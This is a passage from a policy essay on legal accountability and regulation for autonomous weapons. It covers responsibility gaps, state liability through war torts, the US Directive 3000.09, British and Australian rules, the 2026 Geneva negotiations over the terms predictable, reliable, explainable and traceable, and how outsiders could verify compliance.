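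The comparison is imperfect because Green knew what he was doing. If he had not existed, his superiors would not have borne all the blame. Still, Schieman's answer works well when someone ignored a warning. In the version of the ferry case where testers had reported the fault, the officials who left the report in an office are obvious first candidates for blame.

When nobody could have known about a fault, there may be no one to blame, just as when a crane drops its load because a sound-looking cable snaps. Sparrow would say that a weapon, unlike a cable, chooses. According to Schieman, Sparrow has in mind machines with something like beliefs and values. A munition whose receiver has frozen is much more like the cable.

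The danger of sharing responsibility is that each share can become too small for anyone to feel. In the targeting process that Hathaway and Khan describe, the analyst who estimates civilian casualties can feel that the commander forced them to give an unrealistic figure, while the commander can believe the information was good. Both can then blame the intelligence. Autonomous weapons add programmers, data labellers, testers and reviewers to the people who share responsibility.

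The opposite can also happen, and whoever was nearest gets the blame. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites research on aviation accidents which found that people kept blaming pilots even as automation took over more of the flying. Gaeta gives the example of a Tesla on Autopilot that ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people. A court convicted the driver, who was supposed to be supervising. That may have been fair, because the driver could see the road and brake, but it would be less fair to convict a missile operator who had ten seconds to act and a misleading screen.

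### An old gap made wider

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller points out that accidents in war already go unpunished. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who launched it is not a criminal, and neither is a soldier who fires at a civilian vehicle in the honest belief that it is a tank. Heller therefore thinks this gap in responsibility is an objection to autonomous weapons only if they make it larger, and he expects them to make fewer mistakes than people do.

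Suppose human crews carry out 40 wrongful attacks in a war, and in 10 of them someone had a guilty enough state of mind to be prosecuted. No one answers for the other 30. If autonomous weapons carry out only 20 wrongful attacks, but someone is guilty in just one, no one answers for 19. By Heller's measure the gap has shrunk, and 20 fewer groups of victims is a large gain. But the chance that a given victim will see anyone prosecuted has fallen from one in four to one in 20, and commanders have less reason to fear prosecution for carelessness.

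Bo accepts that the gap exists for ordinary weapons, but not that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison properly, because armed forces publish too little about human errors, and because human and machine errors cause each other. For example, the Patriot launch that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003 required both a false radar track and an ambiguous order, so it would be arbitrary to attribute the pilot's death to only human or only machine error.

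Under current law, the gap mostly predates autonomous weapons. Failure to take precautions was already not a war crime, and lawyers were already arguing about recklessness. Autonomy widens the gap by moving the important decisions to an earlier stage, where criminal law handles carelessness badly. A court can ask what a soldier saw before firing a rifle at the wrong person. But when an autonomous munition attacks the wrong ship, any carelessness may have occurred two years earlier in a test office, among people who had no particular victim in mind.

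*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) notes that digital logs may help investigators trace a decision to the person who made it, but opaque software may prevent them from learning why the weapon attacked. For instance, a log would show who lowered the match score from 90 to 70, even if no one could explain why the software matched the ferry.

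### Paying without proving a crime

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed holding states liable in a way similar to domestic tort law. Courts developed tort law when factories and railways began to injure large numbers of people. It makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, without treating every accident as a crime. Under Crootof's proposal, if an autonomous weapon did what would be a serious violation of international humanitarian law, such as shooting down an airliner, the state that used it would have to pay, even if no person had acted intentionally or recklessly.

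She widened the proposal in *War Torts* (2022) so that states would pay for civilian harm from any weapon, whether or not the attack was lawful. The change makes sense because an army that had to pay only for the mistakes of its autonomous weapons could save money by going back to piloted ones that killed more people.

The law of state responsibility does not rule this out. The International Law Commission notes that states must sometimes compensate people for harm from lawful conduct, if a separate rule requires it. The space treaty is such a rule. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars towards the clean-up without either side having to prove carelessness.

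Others have since made related proposals. Albader wants states to accept all the risks of autonomous weapons in advance, which would remove the dispute over force majeure. The Lieber Institute's article suggests dividing liability among programmers, manufacturers and commanders, roughly as product liability law does, and letting victims bring claims in national courts. Dividing liability would give manufacturers a reason to test more, but families would first have to find out who was responsible for what. Crootof's proposal is simpler for families because they would claim against the state.

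The most obvious objection is that states would have to agree. The states that fight most often would pay the most, and they are the least likely to sign. Satellites rarely fall on anyone, but a single month of urban warfare could produce thousands of claims. Armed groups would probably pay nothing, and a state might complain that its enemy could raise the state's costs by placing weapons among civilians.

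Another worry is that compensation could replace prohibition. A rich state might treat the payments as a running cost and lose interest in finding out who had been careless. Crootof intends her scheme to work alongside criminal law, so payment would not protect anyone from prosecution. But governments may well prefer a quiet settlement to a trial, as the United States and Iran did.

Liability without fault still requires proof of who caused the harm. After a drone strike, the victims' families may have only burnt fragments, while the state that launched the drone has the launch records and the software. Unless a no-fault scheme requires the state to hand these over, or presumes it was responsible if it refuses, families could be entitled to compensation but unable to prove whose drone it was.

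## Rules that require reliable weapons and informed operators

Compensation cannot undo a wrong attack, so some governments also have rules meant to prevent one. These rules require armed forces to test autonomous weapons, limit the harm a fault can do and train the people who use them. The American rules are the best known, and diplomats in Geneva have spent three years on an international version.

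### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), aimed to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps this aim. The 2023 version covers autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, but not mines.

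The 2023 directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and, after a software change, check that the safety features still work. In use, a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or prompt the operator for further input.

Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's state, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A display that met this standard would have shown the Gettysburg's crew that their identification system was failing. The armed services must also teach operators and commanders what a weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and review that training periodically.

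None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold. A weapon must be "sufficiently robust", for example, and officials decide what that means in each case. The department's rule on cluster munitions did set a threshold, so anyone could see that the older bomblets did not meet it, and the department had to reverse the rule openly. However, no single threshold would suit both a ship's gun that shoots at missiles and a drone that searches for vehicles near a town.

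Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. Supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review of other weapons when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the department to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

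Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, so how officials classify a weapon can determine whether it is reviewed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that the operator selected. If they are, the swarm is semi-autonomous and does not need the review, even though its operators no longer know where the targets are or what is next to them.

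In mid-2026 a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security argued that officials should clarify the definitions and leave most of the rest unchanged. The memorandum also calls for faster use of AI in war, so a new version could loosen the rules as well as clarify them.

Other American documents already point toward less human involvement and quicker approval. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine does not authorise any particular weapon. A Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but the department has not published the doctrine.

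On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. There is a good case for this limit, because soldiers can die while waiting for a weapon that another service has already cleared. But it is difficult to decide what counts as the same use. Tests of an automatic gun at sea would be poor evidence of how it responds to light aircraft near a town.

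The memorandum also states that delivering a system is a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training. This is consistent with the directive, but the ten-day deadline is much easier to enforce than the training standard.

### British and Australian rules

Britain's main rules cover artificial intelligence, whereas the American directive covers autonomy. In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence said that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their output, and that the systems must be demonstrably reliable. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI sets out how officials should apply these principles. An older automatic gun without AI would come under the American directive but not these British principles, though ordinary British weapon safety rules would still apply.

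The British policy also goes further than the American one by rejecting weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The American directive bans no type of autonomous weapon outright, but calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither government has given a fixed test for what is "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that their phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

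In 2019, Australia described its rules to the Geneva group as a "system of control" with stages running from law and policy before design to an evaluation after use. People receive training and certification when a weapon enters service, and again before they deploy with it. Repeating both is valuable for weapons whose software changes often, since a soldier may train on one version and deploy with a later one.

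### The Geneva drafts

The group of experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had a draft text by December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It recommends that states test autonomous weapons, including with realistic simulations of their use, and give guidance and training to operators and the chain of command. To reduce the risk of unintended engagements, it also recommends that states provide instructions, interfaces that people can understand, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected circumstances. It separately recommends that states counter automation bias.

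Most of this closely resembles the American directive. The draft is more specific about limits on use, which cover the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. It also says that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, for example through machine learning, without a person's involvement.

States "must" investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war, but they only "should" test weapons and train operators. *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the group by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, asks for the testing and training measures to become legal requirements.

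The December draft did not contain the words predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable. Later drafts did, and the words became one of the main disputes of the final week:

| Date | Which of the four terms the text contained |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | None |
| 2 September 2026 | All four |
| 3 September 2026 | Predictable, traceable and "adequately" reliable |
| 4 September 2026, as adopted | None |

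Human Rights Watch lists the loss of the terms as one of the ways Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. That fairly describes the last week, but the December draft did not contain the terms either.

### The case for the four terms

Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest defence of the terms on 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript, arguing that each serves a separate purpose. Before an attack, a commander has to judge whether its effects will be lawful, which is possible only if the weapon is predictable and reliable. After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to find out who was responsible.

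If the radar-hunting munition that dived on a ferry had been predictable, the commander could have known before launch that it might attack ships with the new radar. Traceability would let investigators recover the signal it matched, the software version and the settings. Explainability would also let them learn why an unusual pulse spacing produced a match.

Several states agreed with Pakistan, for slightly different reasons. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with such weapons, wanted to keep predictability and reliability. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, its delegate called the wording "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user wants a weapon with those qualities. Mexico thought the terms would give people the understanding they need for human control and accountability. Peru considered them key to compliance with the law of war. When other states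 proposed deleting the remaining terms the next day, Peru replied that if they were deleted, it would want "explainable" put back.

Mexico and Ukraine also wanted the text to call for realistic simulations. Utrecht University's delegation, also speaking for an Asia-Pacific legal institute, added that tests should take place in "representative and anticipated" conditions. Otherwise a state could test a weapon in a narrow range of settings and use it elsewhere. Britain suggested requiring simulations only "when necessary", since other methods might establish how a weapon performs.

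As another reason for the emphasis on simulation, the chair said the group had adjusted the wording over time so that a battlefield would not become a testing ground.

### The case against them

Russia objected that nobody had defined the terms. "We still do not understand exactly what they mean", its delegate said in the English interpretation, and he was unsure how states would apply them in practice. He offered to work on definitions. A delegation from Nottingham University proposed four definitions the next day, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. They were usable but came about a day before the deadline. The delegation defined reliability, for instance, as the probability that a weapon and its anticipated effects are correct, and traceability as recording and keeping enough data to reconstruct what the weapon did.

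The United States made a more basic objection, with its delegate saying that "there should not be an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" because the law of war contains no such rule. It was willing to work with some of the ideas if the text tied them to distinction, proportionality and precautions. Its own proposed wording retained testing "to assess the reliability" of the weapon, including how it identifies and selects targets. On 3 September, however, it said it would prefer to delete the passage, and Israel agreed, mainly because of the word "traceable".

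"Traceable" and "reliable" are two of the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for its AI in 2020, and the 2023 directive tells developers of autonomous weapons to follow them, so this was not an objection to the ideas themselves. A government can adopt a standard as policy and still refuse to bind itself to other countries to follow it, because it can change its own policy whenever it likes.

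The US delegate was right that no treaty states a general duty to understand a weapon. But Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with the law without predicting a weapon's effects, for example when estimating civilian harm. Utrecht University made the same point about the rules on precaution and proportionality, which don't mention predictability but depend on an attacker being able to foresee the effects of an attack. So the legal link the United States asked for exists, at least for predictability, and Pakistan and Ireland both offered to write it into the text.

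Britain and Australia took a position in between. Britain's delegate said that none of the words "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" has a distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely. People might also take "traceable" to mean that an attack can be traced to the person responsible, whereas engineers usually mean that the data and decision logic behind a system's output can be reconstructed. Britain therefore suggested referring only to explainability. Australia cared less about the labels than about whether people know enough to use their judgment. Both countries wanted a qualifier such as "sufficiently" or "adequately".

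Turkey explained that without the qualifier, a state might have to guarantee that a learning system will behave exactly as predicted, which nobody can promise for any complex system. Pakistan accepted this on 3 September and said it was not seeking absolute predictability.

The qualifier addresses Turkey's objection, and definitions would have addressed Russia's. By the last full day of talks, the real disagreement was over whether to accept any shared standard. Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Panama and others defended the passage, but the group works by consensus, so a few firm objections were enough to remove it.

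### What the adopted report keeps

According to the chair's summary in a later United Nations transcript, the adopted report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) still includes a broad range of measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, and still requires that people be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. The report also includes measures on responsibility and accountability, under which the drafts had listed interfaces, instructions and training.

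In the recorded debate on the eve of adoption, nobody asked to remove testing from the text. Russia proposed a shorter sentence that still called for "realistic simulations in the expected operational environments". It also asked to replace "should" with "are encouraged to" in the paragraph on states providing interfaces, instructions and training.

A small change in wording may matter more than the missing terms. In December, states were to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood". By 3 September, they had to ensure only that these "can be understood". The chair explained that morning, according to the United Nations transcript, that it is difficult to ensure an understanding. No government can guarantee what every soldier understands, but an army could meet the new standard with a clear manual that nobody has read. The crews who fired on the Tornado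 could have understood the Patriot's weaknesses, but nobody had taught them.

Utrecht University had argued that most of the ideas would survive even if the passage with the four terms were cut. The draft banned the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, which covers much of predictability. Its paragraphs on testing and biased data dealt with reliability, and its requirement that people can understand the weapon dealt with explainability. Traceability had the weakest substitute, so the delegation proposed a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. Without such a duty, a state that promised to investigate an attack that went wrong might not have the records to do so.

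The chair also removed a paragraph that barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Turkey had objected that this would affect defence procurement and industry, and that treaties normally impose such bans only on particular weapons, such as chemical ones. Germany, Austria and others regretted the removal. Human Rights Watch says the adopted text also no longer refers to design and development or to ethical considerations. After these cuts, the text mostly covers the use of weapons, although the people who design and test a weapon have the best chance of finding its faults.

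### The Red Cross proposal and the November mandate

The ICRC has asked for stricter rules since 2021. It wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or use prevents anyone from "sufficiently" understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. For all others, it proposes limiting their targets and the duration, area and scale of their use, allowing them only where civilians are absent, and requiring a human supervisor who can step in and switch them off.

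The word "sufficiently" is the same qualifier Britain and Australia wanted, so even the best-known supporter of a ban does not ask for perfect prediction. The larger difference is that the ICRC's ban would cover design as well as use, so a state could not build an unpredictable weapon and keep it for a future war. The December draft would ban only the use of a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited in the circumstances, as the law of war already requires. The ICRC would also require that people can explain the effects, which would be hard for weapons with learned target recognition.

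By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Austria warned that another round of discussion would not settle anything. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted states to choose their own methods of human control. In November 2026 the parties agreed to develop an instrument by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

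That leaves the central question undecided, because the same sentence about testing could become a treaty obligation or advice. If it were binding, a state that fielded an untested weapon would break the law even if the weapon never hit the wrong target. If it were not, the failure to test would matter mainly after something had gone wrong, when lawyers could cite the agreed text as evidence of which precautions states considered feasible. Because decisions require consensus, any state can block a binding text.

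### What an outsider could check

Whatever its legal force, a rule is worth more if someone other than the state can find out whether the state follows it. Most of these rules do poorly on that test:

| Requirement | What an outsider could check | What depends on the state's word |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | Results that the state publishes or shares with a buyer | How many trials took place, in what conditions, and what failed |
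| Understandable interface | How crews cope with it, if the state lets someone watch | Whether they use the same version in war |
| Training in capabilities and limits | Published manuals and course outlines | Whether operators understand the weapon |
| Legal review | Whether the state has a procedure | The evidence and the conclusion |
| Limits on time, area and number of attacks | Mechanical timers and other hardware in captured weapons | The settings on a particular mission |
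| Self-destruction or deactivation | How many weapons lie unexploded or still active after a battle | Claimed failure rates |
| Investigation of wrong attacks | Damage, wreckage and witnesses | Logs, orders and what the operator saw |

Outsiders can learn most about weapons from what armies leave behind. Duds on the ground in Lebanon allowed clearance teams to show that the M85's claimed failure rate was wrong. In Zaporizhzhia, specialists learned something about Russia's drones from unencrypted computers, but Russia can encrypt future ones. Even a captured drone in perfect condition would not show how well its operator understood it.

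A reliability figure is hard to check from outside even when a state cooperates. If inspectors watched 30 firings without a failure, they could rule out only failure rates above about one in ten. To check a lower rate, they would need the state's own test records, but states keep these from their enemies, as the Pentagon did when it took its testing reports off the public internet. American law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves or deploys. Congress can therefore see more than the public, but it still relies on the Pentagon's own account.

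Predictability might be easier to test than reliability. Inspectors could record 100 situations, ask trained operators what the weapon would do in each, and feed the recordings to its software. If the operators were right 90 times, their true accuracy would probably be between 82 and 95 per cent. Nobody would have to reveal any code. The state being inspected could still cheat by choosing its best crew or by installing different software the following week. The result would also apply only to situations like those recorded.

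States are a long way from allowing outside inspection of their weapons tests. In September, Russia wanted to delete the draft paragraph on national mechanisms for investigating possible violations, calling it an attempt to interfere in internal affairs. Pakistan replied that the mechanisms were internal by definition and that each state could design its own. Governments that resist a promise to investigate themselves are unlikely to admit inspectors to their test ranges. The drafts encouraged states to exchange practices on legal reviews voluntarily, and Britain thought this could build confidence, but each state would choose what to share.

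States could make their logs more trustworthy without giving away secrets. After each mission, a state could send a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the log, which is a short code calculated from the file. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the file. If a ferry sank a week later and the state produced its log, the neutral body could check whether anyone had changed it since the mission. This would not prevent the state from withholding the log or recording false data.
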